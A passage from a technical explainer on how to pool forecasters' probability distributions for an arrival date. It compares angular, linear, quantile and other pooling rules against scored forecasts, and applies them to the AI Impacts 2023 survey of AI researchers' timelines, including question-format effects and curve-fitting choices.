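Taylor and Meng control the width in another way, by choosing a direction between vertical and horizontal. Angular combining draws a line that slopes downward to the right across the graph of the CDFs. The line meets each forecaster's curve once, and the average of those meeting points is a point on the pooled curve. Sliding the line along the graph without changing its slope traces out the rest. If xᵢ is the date at which the line meets forecaster i's curve, then

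F(Σ wᵢxᵢ) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(xᵢ)

The rule is the quantile average when the line is horizontal (0°) and the linear pool when it is vertical (90°). Angles in between depend on how the axes are scaled, so Taylor and Meng first rescale the horizontal axis to have a length of 1. They suggest that the axis cover at least the 1% to 99% quantiles of every forecast. For A and B, this range runs from 2025.0 to 2056.6, so a 45° line falls by 100 percentage points over 31.6 years. One such line meets A's curve at 65.5% in 2033.2 and B's at 34.5% in 2043.0. The average of these points is 50% at 2038.1, which is the pooled median.

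At every angle, the pooled mean is the weighted average of the forecasters' means, and the variance is lower than the linear pool's. Taylor and Meng prove that the variance rises steadily with the angle when the forecasts have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and the same scale. The method also works when a forecaster's CDF has a flat section, for example because they ruled out arrival during certain years. The quantile average has no unique date to use at such a section.

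To fit the angle, they try every whole number of degrees from 0 to 90 and keep the one with the best past score. If there are no past outcomes, they suggest 45°, or 22.5° or 67.5° for someone who prefers one of the two averages. Another option is to choose the angle that gives a particular standard deviation, such as 5.8 years for A and B, halfway between those of the quantile average and the linear pool. The suggested angles and the chosen standard deviation are reasonable compromises, but they aren't based on evidence about the right width.

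Angular combining is not flexibly dispersive. If all forecasters give the same curve, every line meets all the curves at one point, so the pool is that curve at every angle. The method can change how much the forecasters' disagreement widens the pool, but it can't correct shared overconfidence when they agree. Adjusting c, or α and β, can correct that overconfidence.

Yu and colleagues point out that the angle is very sensitive to the scale of the axis and to outlying forecasts. If one forecaster's late tail made the axis ten times longer, a 45° line would be a tenth as steep per year, and the result would be close to the quantile average. They therefore define angles relative to the quantiles of the linear pool, which removes the dependence on scale.

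They also propose radial averaging, in which the lines fan out from one or more fixed points. This allows horizontal averaging in the tails and vertical averaging in the middle, or the reverse. The lines must not cross between the highest and lowest CDFs, or the result might not be a CDF. They fit the method by searching a grid of possible positions for the fixed points.

Radial averaging can produce distributions narrower than the quantile average or wider than the linear pool. But the proofs assume forecasts with the same mean, and the difference can be tiny. For two normal forecasts with the same mean and standard deviations of 3 and 5 years, the 10% quantile of the narrow version is only about a month from that of the quantile average. Yu and colleagues report that radial averaging scored better than the other three averages for most groups of US states in Covid data, where many weeks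 of outcomes were available to fit it.

### When there is nothing to fit

For a one-off arrival date, an analyst has to take c, α, β or the angle from other questions, preferably ones the same people answered with the same method. This assumes that forecasters are as overconfident, and share as much information, on the new question as on the old ones.

The fitted values vary enough to make that assumption doubtful. The c values of 0.77 for temperatures and 0.94 for stock returns would correct a pool by quite different amounts. Taylor and Meng also fitted angles to surveys of economists. For US growth, the angle stayed at about 75° for most of the period, while for US inflation it fluctuated early on and then rose from 0° to about 50°. For growth and inflation in the European Central Bank's survey, it was 90° almost throughout. An angle fitted to one economic variable would have been a poor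 guide to another, even though the forecasts all came from professionals looking no more than a year ahead.

The precision of the estimate of c also depends on the number of past questions. In a simulation with 500 training cases, Gneiting and Ranjan estimated c at 0.78 with a standard error of 0.03. With 20 cases the standard error would be about 0.15, and an estimate of 0.78 would be hard to distinguish from 1, the value at which no correction is needed.

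They therefore suggest that the ordinary linear pool may be the best choice when training data are scarce. When each expert is well calibrated, they lean towards the spread-adjusted pool because it has a single, easily interpreted parameter. For overconfident experts, they consider c = 1 a useful choice. An analyst who has no track record for the experts must therefore judge whether they are overconfident before choosing which way to adjust. For A and B, c = 1.5 would raise the standard deviation to 9.0 years, and c = 0.77 would lower it to 7.2.

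The rules differ much more in the probability of late arrival than in the median. For A and B, the medians differ by about three years, while the chance of arrival after the start of 2045 ranges from 0.3% to 25%. The parameters in the last three rows are illustrative because there are no outcomes to fit them to.

| Equal weights | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Arrival before 2035 | Arrival after the start of 2045 |
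|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (also the vertical median) | 2029.5 | 2036.9 | 2049.2 | 43% | 25% |
| Quantile average (also the horizontal median) | 2033.4 | 2038.5 | 2043.6 | 19% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2030.8 | 2035.4 | 2040.1 | 45% | 0.4% |
| Log-odds average of CDFs | 2032.9 | 2036.9 | 2040.4 | 26% | 0.3% |
| Spread-adjusted pool, c = 0.77 | 2030.1 | 2036.9 | 2048.2 | 45% | 25% |
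| Beta-transformed pool, α = β = 2 | 2031.2 | 2036.9 | 2046.4 | 40% | 16% |
| Angular average, 45° | 2031.9 | 2038.1 | 2046.1 | 24% | 12% |

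## How the methods score on forecasts with known outcomes

Researchers have scored the pooling rules on economic surveys, expert judgments, epidemics, electricity prices and the output of neural networks. The results conflict, partly because the tests use different measures. In the tables, a positive percentage means a better score than the equal-weight linear pool's, and a negative percentage means a worse one.

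### Economic surveys

In the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists estimate how likely US growth and inflation are to fall in each of several ranges. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* reports that the quantile average outperformed the linear pool on these forecasts, whether the pool was underconfident or overconfident. The result is surprising where the pool was overconfident, because the quantile average is even narrower than the pool.

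In *Quantile Aggregation of Density Forecasts*, Busetti (2017) compared quantile averaging with linear and logarithmic averages of densities. According to Taylor and Meng, he weighted forecasts by their logarithmic scores and found that combining quantiles predicted quarterly growth and inflation more accurately than combining probabilities.

Taylor and Meng repeated the survey comparison with data up to the end of 2023 and added the European Central Bank's survey. The typical US survey had just over 30 forecasters and the typical European one about 50. They turned each economist's answers into a CDF by joining the points with straight lines, and scored forecasts for the current calendar year with the CRPS. They used the first 12 or 13 quarters of each series only to fit the angle for angular averaging, and refitted the angle each year.

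| Series | Quarters of data | Quantile average | Angular average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US growth | 168 | −0.2% | +0.6% |
| US inflation | 221 | +1.4% | +1.6% |
| Euro-area growth | 100 | −1.3% | 0.0% |
| Euro-area inflation | 100 | −1.6% | 0.0% |
| Euro-area unemployment | 100 | −2.9% | −0.9% |

The quantile average's advantage in the 2013 result holds only for US inflation, where it is small. On the European survey, quantile averaging did slightly worse. None of the differences exceeds 3%, and Taylor and Meng report no significance tests for them. They did find that quantile and angular averaging performed particularly well in the tails, which is unexpected because the usual worry is that the quantile average's tails are too thin.

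A single rule may not suit the whole distribution. In *Quantile density combination*, Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2022) gave each forecast of US growth different weights at different quantiles, and they report better results than commonly used combination schemes produced. Their forecasts came from statistical models, so an analyst can compute each model's past scores at each quantile. Taylor and Meng did not try weighting the economists in the surveys, because their individual records were too short.

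### Expert judgment and performance weights

The strongest evidence against quantile averaging comes from Cooke. He used 49 studies in which 530 experts gave distributions for quantities they were unsure about. The experts also gave distributions for 580 "calibration" questions from their own fields, to which the researchers knew the answers. Cooke tested the experts and their pooled forecasts for what he calls statistical accuracy.

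The test works on the stated quantiles. An expert who gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divides the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Write pᵢ for these expected shares, sᵢ for the observed shares and N for the number of questions. The test statistic is

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

A range with no true values in it contributes zero. The statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom when the expert is calibrated and N is large. Statistical accuracy is the resulting p-value, the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly. If an expert answers ten questions and the true values fall 3, 2, 3 and 2 times in the four ranges, the statistic is 10.6 and the p-value is about 0.014, so the test rejects the expert at the 5% level. With counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, the p-value is about 0.10 and the expert passes,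 even though four of the ten true values fall in the two outer ranges, which together should contain only one in ten.

Only 140 of the 530 experts, or 26%, passed at the 5% level. The pooled forecasts did as follows.

| | Linear pool, equal weights | Quantile average | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies rejected at the 5% level | 2 | 28 | 3 |
| Studies rejected at the 0.1% level | 1 | 15 | 1 |
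| Average statistical accuracy | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Average informativeness | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Average combined score | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

Most of these experts were therefore too confident or biased. Averaging their probabilities nearly always produced a forecast that passed, while averaging their quantiles produced one that failed in more than half of the studies.

However, the test detects overconfidence more easily than excessive width. If a pool with three stated quantiles were so wide that its 90% range contained every answer, with half of the answers on each side of the median, the test would need 38 questions to reject it at the 5% level. None of the 49 studies had more than 21. Having only two rejections is therefore good evidence that the linear pool was seldom badly overconfident, but it can't show that the pool wasn't too wide.

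Cooke measures width separately, by informativeness, which compares a forecast with a flat background distribution and is higher for narrower forecasts. The combined score is informativeness multiplied by statistical accuracy. The quantile average and the equal-weight linear pool have almost the same combined score on average, although the linear pool does better in about two thirds of the studies. The quantile average tends to do either very well or very badly.

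Performance weighting, which Cooke set out in a 1991 book, uses the calibration questions to decide how much weight each expert gets. An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times informativeness, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst then uses the weights in a linear pool. The version in the table measures informativeness separately for each question, so an expert can have more weight on one question than on another.

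Suppose A had a statistical accuracy of 0.1 and an informativeness of 1.5, and B had 0.4 and 1.0. Their products are 0.15 and 0.40, so A would get 27% of the weight and B 73%. The linear pool's median would move from 2036.9 to 2042.6, a much larger change than switching to the quantile average makes.

Performance weights had the best combined score in 40 of the 49 studies. This comparison is biased in their favor, as Cooke acknowledges, because the same questions determined both the weights and the score.

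Cooke also compared the errors of the medians alone. As a share of the true value, the typical error (the geometric mean) was 43% for the linear pool's median and 63% for the average of the experts' medians. The arithmetic mean errors were 3.8 and 1,472 times the true value, respectively. Some experts must have missed by several orders of magnitude, and one such miss can dominate an average of their medians. Forecast years rarely differ by that much, so this comparison matters less for dates than the calibration comparison does.

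### Covid deaths and flu admissions

The largest comparisons between rules come from epidemics, where many teams forecast the same numbers every week. Taylor and Meng used the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, for the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They had 84 weekly rounds and used the first ten only for fitting. Each team gave 23 quantiles, and the score averages the penalties at those levels, which approximates the CRPS. The overall figure averages the proportional improvements across the 52 series so that the largest states do not dominate.

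| Rule | US national | All 52 series |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | +5.5% | −5.0% |
| Median | +3.7% | +1.9% |
| Angular average, fitted angle | +4.8% | +0.8% |
| Angular average, fixed at 67.5° | +5.3% | +1.4% |
| Linear pool after exterior trimming | +5.6% | +2.8% |
| Beta-transformed linear pool | +14.6% | −1.4% |
| Linear pool, weights from past scores | +6.8% | +2.0% |
| Quantile average, weights from past scores | +12.1% | −1.0% |
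| Angular average, weights from past scores | +11.6% | +2.7% |

One average did better at national level and the other at state level, although the forecasts came from the same teams, using largely the same methods in the same weeks. Both averages have the same mean, so the difference must come from the width and shape of the pooled distributions. Outlying forecasts explain little of it. Removing the forecasts with the highest and lowest means improved the quantile average from −5.0% to −1.2%, but it also improved the linear pool by 2.8%, so the gap narrowed only from 5.0 to 4.0 percentage points.

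Taylor and Meng tested a method that applied, each week, whichever of the linear pool and the quantile average had scored better so far. It correctly used the quantile average every week for the national series, but over all 52 series it scored 1.0% worse than the linear pool alone. The beta-transformed pool also did very well nationally and badly in the states. A short record may not be enough to fit its extra parameters well. Trimming and the median gave smaller gains, but improved on the linear pool both nationally and overall.

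The quantile average was less accurate than the linear pool overall, but more accurate at the most extreme upper quantiles, even across all series. Angular averaging performed well in both tails, while the linear pool was more competitive in the middle of the distribution.

Shandross and colleagues ran a similar test on weekly flu admissions to US hospitals. They pooled forecasts for 54 locations, one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts came from 42 models by 25 teams and were made on 53 dates in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. The weighted interval score penalizes wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them, so lower scores are better. The figures exclude the national total.

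| Rule | Weighted interval score | Average error of the median | Outcomes in the 50% range | Outcomes in the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 34.4 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of the quantiles | 37.7 | 52.1 | 48% | 81% |
| Quantile average | 39.5 | 54.6 | 46% | 78% |
| Simple baseline | 47.1 | 57.2 | 50% | 78% |

The quantile average's score is about 15% worse than the linear pool's, the largest gap between them in any of these forecasting contests. Much of the gap comes from the 2022–23 season, which had an unusually early and large peak. Shandross and colleagues found that the linear pool's wide intervals helped when many models were overconfident about the peak, whereas the quantile methods did better in the milder season and in calmer periods. Two seasons are a small sample, even with many weekly forecasts in each. Completing the tails with a lognormal instead of a normal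 distribution changed the linear pool's score by no more than 0.001.

### Electricity prices and neural networks

Taylor and Meng's longest test used day-ahead electricity prices on the Nord Pool exchange, with a separate series for each hour of the day and four years of test days. They used four statistical models. The crudest used the spread of prices at the same hour over the previous 28 days as its forecast, and its CRPS was much worse than the other three models' scores.

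| Models pooled | Quantile average | Linear pool, weighted | Quantile average, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −2.6% | +6.1% | +5.3% |
| Three | −1.4% | +3.9% | +4.1% |
| Four | −1.2% | +1.9% | +1.8% |

With equal weights, the linear pool did better than the quantile average each time. With three models, its advantage was statistically significant in 7 of the 24 hourly series, while the quantile average had no significant advantage in any. When past scores set the weights, the two methods were almost level, and the quantile average was slightly ahead with three models. Part of its deficit under equal weights therefore came from giving a bad model as much weight as the others. With two models, the equal-weight linear pool did worse than the better model alone, so the choice of weights mattered more than whether probabilities or quantiles were averaged. The beta-transformed pool, which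 had done poorly on the short Covid records, matched the best method here, weighted angular averaging.

In other work on such data, no method was consistently more accurate. Taylor and Meng cite two electricity-price studies in which averaging probabilities was more accurate, one in which averaging quantiles was more accurate, and a study of wave heights in which the two were about equal.

Training a neural network involves random choices, so analysts often train several copies, called a deep ensemble, from different random starting points and pool their forecasts. The copies use the same data and model, and their disagreement is mostly noise. This comes closest to the case quantile averaging seems designed for. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, compared the two averages on such ensembles, using simulated data and wind gusts in Germany.

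In the first simulation, the outcomes were normally distributed around a value that depended on five inputs. Networks that gave normal distributions were already close to calibrated. For these, the quantile average closed up to 12.5% of the gap between the typical network's CRPS and the best possible CRPS, while the linear pool closed at most 2.5%. Networks that instead gave a probability for each of a set of bins produced distributions that were too wide, and for these the quantile average and the linear pool did equally well. A version of the quantile average with a fitted scale did much better because it could narrow the combined distribution.

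The second simulation had skewed outcomes, which a normal curve can't represent. For the networks that gave normal distributions, the linear pool scored better than quantile averaging, even though its intervals were wider and covered too many outcomes. Averaging the quantiles of normal curves always gives another normal curve, but a linear pool of them can have a different shape. In forecasts of wind gusts up to 18 hours ahead, quantile averaging had the better CRPS with all three types of network tested. Schulz and Lerch limit their recommendation to deep ensembles and note that the linear pool may represent the possibilities better when the models or their data differ.

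### Does overconfidence explain the results?

The results may conflict because the linear pool adds width, so it does better when the individual forecasts are too narrow, while the quantile average does better when they are calibrated or too wide. Several of the results fit this explanation. Three quarters of Cooke's experts failed his test, and the linear pool was far better calibrated than the quantile average. In the flu test, ten of the contributing models made forecasts for at least 80% of the two seasons. All ten were too narrow, with 95% ranges that contained between 45% and 92% of outcomes, and the linear pool scored better. In the first simulation, the networks were nearly calibrated and the quantile average did better.

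Width doesn't explain every result, because the distribution's shape mattered more in two cases. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that the quantile average scored better even where the linear pool was overconfident, and the linear pool scored better in the simulation with skewed outcomes even where it was too wide.

A simple calculation shows that the explanation must also account for how much of their error the forecasters share. Suppose two forecasters each give a normal distribution with the same claimed standard deviation, and the errors in their central dates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 years. The pools then have the following average CRPS, in years.

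| Claimed standard deviation | Linear pool, independent misses | Quantile average, independent misses | Linear pool, correlation 0.8 | Quantile average, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.86 | 2.91 | 3.76 | 4.05 |
| 3 years | 2.61 | 2.45 | 3.37 | 3.44 |
| 6 years (honest) | 2.68 | 2.48 | 3.22 | 3.21 |

If the misses are independent, the linear pool does better only when the forecasters claim less than about 1.4 years, under a quarter of the true figure. Averaging the two dates cancels part of their errors, which offsets much of the effect of overconfidence. If the misses have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cancels little of the error, so the linear pool does better even when the forecasters are only mildly overconfident, claiming just under about 5.2 years.

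The same example shows how Cooke could reach the opposite conclusion from Lichtendahl and colleagues without either being wrong. When the misses are independent and the forecasters claim 3 years, the quantile average has the lower CRPS, but its 90% range contains the outcome only about three quarters of the time. It would therefore do well in a contest scored by CRPS but badly in a test of calibration. Calibration matters more to a planner who needs a reliable outer limit, while the CRPS matters more to one whose losses are proportional to the error.

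### From weeks to decades

Nearly all of these contests involve short horizons: under a day for wind gusts, a day for electricity prices, four weeks for the epidemics and at most a year for the economic surveys. The forecasters also learned soon afterwards how they had done and could adjust their spreads. Someone who forecasts an arrival date in the 2040s gets no such feedback on that question, so there is less reason to expect a realistic spread. The limited evidence on longer horizons is consistent with this. Shandross and colleagues report that a trimmed linear pool did best for longer-range Covid projections (months ahead), where models tended to be more overconfident, while linear pools of short-range forecasts tend to be too wide.

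Large numbers of scored forecasts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 52 Covid series rose and fell in many of the same waves, and the ranking of the flu methods depended heavily on one unusual peak. A capability arrives only once, with no earlier seasons to compare, so the percentages from these contests are a poor guide to how much better one rule would do than another at forecasting its arrival date.

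Overconfidence and shared errors are a better guide, since they can occur at any horizon. Forecasters of a distant technology read much of the same evidence and may all miss the same obstacle or breakthrough, which would make their errors highly correlated. If they are also overconfident, this correlation favours the linear pool over the quantile average. But forecasters who share an error also tend to agree, and the linear pool then adds little width.

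Cooke's studies are the closest to the arrival-date problem in one respect, because the experts answered one-off questions instead of issuing a forecast every week. They also show how hard it is to choose a rule from the forecasts alone. In both a study on the link between IQ and earnings and one labelled "puig-oil", some experts' ranges did not overlap, and the experts were about equally informative. The quantile average passed the test in the IQ study, with a statistical accuracy of 0.45, but failed in puig-oil, with about 2 in 10 billion. The equal-weight linear pool passed in both. Across all 49 studies, neither the number of experts nor the number of questions predicted the quantile average's accuracy well. Cooke concludes that nobody could have anticipated the failure without knowing the true values.

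An organizer could get some true values by asking A and B calibration questions about technical milestones that will resolve within a year or two, or about past ones whose dates they don't know. The organizer could then compare the true dates with the ranges A and B gave. About ten questions, the usual number in Cooke's smaller studies, would reveal gross overconfidence but little else, as shown by the expert who passed despite missing four of ten. None of these tests measures whether experts who are well calibrated on next year's milestones are also well calibrated on the 2040s.

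## Eliciting and fitting dates in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs a series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey, whose extreme answers distorted the log-odds average, had 2,778 respondents. Its best-known result is a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

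AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the headline year of 2047 was calculated from the raw answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs, then averaged the fitted CDFs at every year. The result is an equal-weight linear pool. Its median is 2047, which may not be a year that any respondent named.

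### Two ways to ask for a date

Half of the respondents answered fixed-probability questions, such as how many years until they saw a 50% chance of the milestone. The other half answered fixed-year questions, such as how likely the milestone was within 20 years. For some respondents the milestone was machines doing every task, and for others it was "full automation of labor", which means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Adamczewski gives the raw answers, which had these medians:

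| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For tasks, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% (the fixed-probability format) gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the chance within a given number of years (the fixed-year format) gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% only for 40 years. If the format made no difference, the fixed-year median for 20 years should have been about 50% too, because taking the median of the dates or of the probabilities gives the same curve. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so a difference in who answered is unlikely to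 explain a gap this large.

The same thing happened with questions about single occupations. Half of the fixed-year respondents gave at least a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, while about 85% of fixed-probability respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance. The median fixed-year answer for 2073 was 90%, but more than 85% of fixed-probability respondents gave a year before 2073 for a 90% chance.

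The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. With fixed-probability questions, the median 50% date was 20 years away for tasks and 70 for occupations. With fixed-year questions, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the survey's main paper, calls this surprising because an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation, or nearly so.

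Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they mention two differences besides the definitions. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Respondents asked about all occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking of such an occupation first may well lead someone to give a later date.

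### Which format to believe

Psychologists and decision analysts have compared similar formats on questions with known answers. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had people compare uncertain quantities with a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size represents a probability. They either fixed the value and varied the probability or fixed the probability and varied the value, and found a slight but consistent advantage for fixing the value.

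Other experiments compared stated probabilities with ranges that should contain the answer with a given probability. A 90% range, from the 5% to the 95% quantile, is a pair of fixed-probability answers. Klayman and colleagues (1999) found overconfidence of about 5 percentage points for stated probabilities and 45 points for 90% ranges, and Juslin and colleagues (1999) also found that ranges produced worse calibration. Budescu and Du (2007) had accounting students answer in both formats about the prices of 40 stocks, and found no difference in miscalibration between the formats. The students' 90% ranges were too narrow, their 50% ranges were too wide, and their 70% ranges were about right.

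On balance, this evidence is a weak reason to prefer fixed-year questions. But it is mostly about the width of distributions, whereas the two halves of the AI survey differ mainly in how far away they put the milestone. None of these experiments can show whether 20 years or 40 is the better estimate.

The question format greatly affects the headline forecast. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date for tasks was 17 years away (2040) among fixed-probability respondents and 34 years away (2057) among fixed-year respondents. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, and would have been different if the survey had split respondents between them in another proportion. By comparison, the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The format could not have caused that change, because both surveys used both kinds of question.

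### What an analyst can pool without a curve

Each question format suits one direction of averaging. Respondents asked about fixed years all give probabilities for the same years, so an analyst can average those probabilities directly. For tasks, the means were 18%, 35% and 55% at 10, 20 and 40 years, which are exact points on the linear pool for that half of the sample. A straight line between the last two points crosses 50% at about 35 years, close to the 34 years that Grace and colleagues report. Fitting about 800 separate curves therefore barely changed the median for this group.

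With fixed-probability answers, the analyst can combine the years directly instead. The median years for tasks (5, 20 and 50) are exact points on the median curve. But a few enormous answers make the quantile average useless, because they raised the mean answer for a 50% chance to 1,310 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an earlier expert survey, reported median years. Its median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

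Combining the two formats is harder. Suppose a fixed-probability respondent answers 5, 20 and 50 years. The chance they give to arrival within 30 years must be between 50% and 90%, but they haven't said exactly what it is. To average it with a fixed-year respondent's chance within 30 years, the analyst needs a curve for each person. The same problem arises within the fixed-year group when combining tasks with occupations, because one set of questions stopped at 40 years and the other at 50. It also arises when comparing surveys, because "within 20 years" meant by 2042 in the 2022 survey and by 2043 in the 2023 survey.

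An analyst could avoid most of the fitting by taking medians within each format, drawing a smooth curve through each set of three medians, and combining those two curves instead of 1,714. But this gives each format a fixed share of the result and loses the individual curves, so it isn't the same as taking the median of everyone's curve. With means instead of medians, it would also combine a quantile average from one format with a linear pool from the other.

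### Three answers and two parameters

A gamma distribution starts at zero and has a tail to the right. It has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ, and its CDF is

F(x) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ t^(k−1) e^(−t) dt, with t running from 0 to x/θ

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Changing θ stretches the whole curve along the time axis, so the ratio between any two quantiles depends only on k. Once two answers have fixed k and θ, the third quantile follows from them, whatever the respondent said about it.

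A respondent might expect a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 10 and a 90% chance within 50. The second date is twice the first, which requires a shape of about 4.5, and the dates themselves then require a scale of about 2.4 years. The resulting curve reaches 90% at 17.6 years instead of the respondent's 50.

The analyst therefore needs a rule for choosing among imperfect fits. AI Impacts minimized the squared error of the probabilities,

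Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the respondent's probability and p̂ᵢ is the fitted curve's probability at the same date. Adamczewski argues for the log loss instead:

−Σ [pᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

For this respondent the two criteria choose very different gamma curves.

| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's answer | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Gamma with the smallest squared error | 10% | 50% | 99.9996% |
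| Gamma with the smallest log loss | about 20% | about 37% | about 92% |

The least-squares curve passes through the first two answers and misses the third. This miss adds little to the squared error because a probability can't exceed 100%, so overshooting a 90% answer adds at most 0.1², or 0.01. Undershooting a 10% answer also adds at most 0.01, but missing a 50% answer can add up to 0.25. When a gamma distribution can't match all three answers, least squares will therefore often fit one of the outer two poorly.

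Adamczewski found that where the fit to the survey data was poor, the worst-fitting point was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He calculated from the unrounded figures that this changes the odds by a factor of 777. The error is no worse than fitting 60% to an answer of 50% under squared error, but about 26 times worse under log loss, measured as the excess over the lowest possible loss in each case.

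Log loss has no upper limit as the fitted probability approaches 100%, so an outer answer can't be ignored in this way. But the resulting curve still doesn't match the respondent's view. In the example, its median is almost 15 years, although the respondent said 10. If the headline result is a median year, that error matters more than an exaggerated tail. The curve has only two parameters, so a better fitting criterion only spreads the error differently.

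The alternative is a family flexible enough to match all three answers. Adamczewski used curves based on interpolation, which are smooth and pass exactly through any number of points. The method is proprietary, though he published the fitted curves. A third parameter may not be enough, since he tried the generalized gamma distribution, which has three, and it did not seem able to fit three arbitrary points. *Scientific methods for integrating expert knowledge in Bayesian models* (Perepolkin, 2024) uses quantile-parameterized distributions, which take the expert's stated quantiles as their parameters and so suit fixed-probability answers.

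Adamczewski accepts that any full curve, even one that fits three points perfectly, imposes assumptions absent from the data. He objects to the gamma distribution because it also overrides respondents' actual answers, and because nobody had given a reason for choosing it. A theoretical reason could justify overriding the answers. For example, if experts thought of a quantity as the sum of many small independent contributions, an analyst might impose a normal distribution even on answers that don't fit it.

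### Why the choice of curve hardly changed the result

Adamczewski found that the choice of distribution family barely affected the pooled curve. Switching from squared error to log loss had hardly any effect, and switching to flexible distributions had only slightly more. His code, *espai* by tadamcz, also includes options for the Weibull and generalized gamma distributions, and neither changed the aggregate much. He has high confidence that flexible distributions are an improvement, but rates their numerical impact as minimal.

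He expected the systematic errors in the gamma fits to have a larger effect, and says he doesn't fully understand why they didn't. One likely reason is that most of the fits were acceptable, though he judged more than 15% of the least-squares fits to be extremely poor.

Another reason is the pooling rule. If 15% of the fitted curves overshot a 90% answer by the maximum of 10 points, all at the same date, the linear pool would rise by only 1.5 points. The median would not move if those respondents were already above it. Adamczewski's finding therefore supports being less strict about fitting for the linear pool and the median, but not for the log-odds average, which depends heavily on the fitted tails.

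The result is also most reliable near the dates and probabilities that the survey asked about. Fixed-year respondents who considered all occupations gave no probabilities for dates beyond 50 years, and their median answer at 50 years was only 10%. Most of the typical respondent's curve therefore lies beyond the last date in the survey questions. Three standard families of distributions can each match the three median answers, 0%, 2% and 10%, to within a percentage point.

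| Family | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | 142 | 277 |
| Gamma | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 158 | 366 |
| Lognormal | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | 229 | 1,047 |

The respondent's answers give no reason to choose one of these over another. The pooled median for all occupations is 2116, 93 years after the survey, so it depends partly on the distribution family even if every individual fit looks excellent. Asking about 100 and 200 years as well would help more than any improvement in the fitting method. For tasks, the pooled median of 24 years is well inside the range of the questions, so the choice of family matters much less.

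### From individual curves to a headline year

Adamczewski changed both the curves and the pooling rule, and combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. Together, these changes produced a quite different result.

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean of gamma CDFs | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean of gamma CDFs | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
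| Tasks and occupations together, median of flexible CDFs | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation for occupations gives a 50% date of 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the paper by Grace and colleagues.

The 50% date is 26 years later in the last row, which uses the median, than in the first, which uses the mean. Most of that shift comes from adding the occupations answers, not from switching to the median. Adamczewski reports that when he keeps the two questions separate, his preferred settings give median years very similar to the published ones.

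The table is enough to separate the two effects roughly. Suppose an analyst merged the questions with equal weight, as Adamczewski did by resampling the smaller group, but still took the mean of the CDFs. Around 2048, the tasks curve is at about 50% and the occupations curve at about 20%, so the merged curve would be at about 35%. In 2110, the two curves are at 80% and 50%, so the merged curve would be at 65%. Linear interpolation between the published points puts the merged median near 2080, or somewhat earlier if the curves flatten over time. Merging alone would therefore move the median into roughly the same decade as his estimate of 2073.

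The median itself narrows the spread. His version gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, whereas the merged mean would give about 35% and a little under 65% by those dates. Flexible curves also contributed to these differences, but he found their effect minimal.

Adamczewski also compared the mean and median of the original gamma curves, keeping each question separate. For tasks, for all occupations and for each of four single occupations, the median gave a lower chance of arrival by early dates, a higher chance of arrival by late dates, and a more concentrated distribution.

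The raw fixed-year answers show the early part of this pattern. For tasks within 10 years, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18%, because a minority gave much higher probabilities. For all occupations within 20 years, the median was 2% and the mean 12%. Around 2080 to 2100, the answers for occupations form two clusters, near 0% and near 100%. By 2500, most of the fitted curves for occupations are close to 100%, but a minority are still very low and lower the mean, so the mean of CDFs doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

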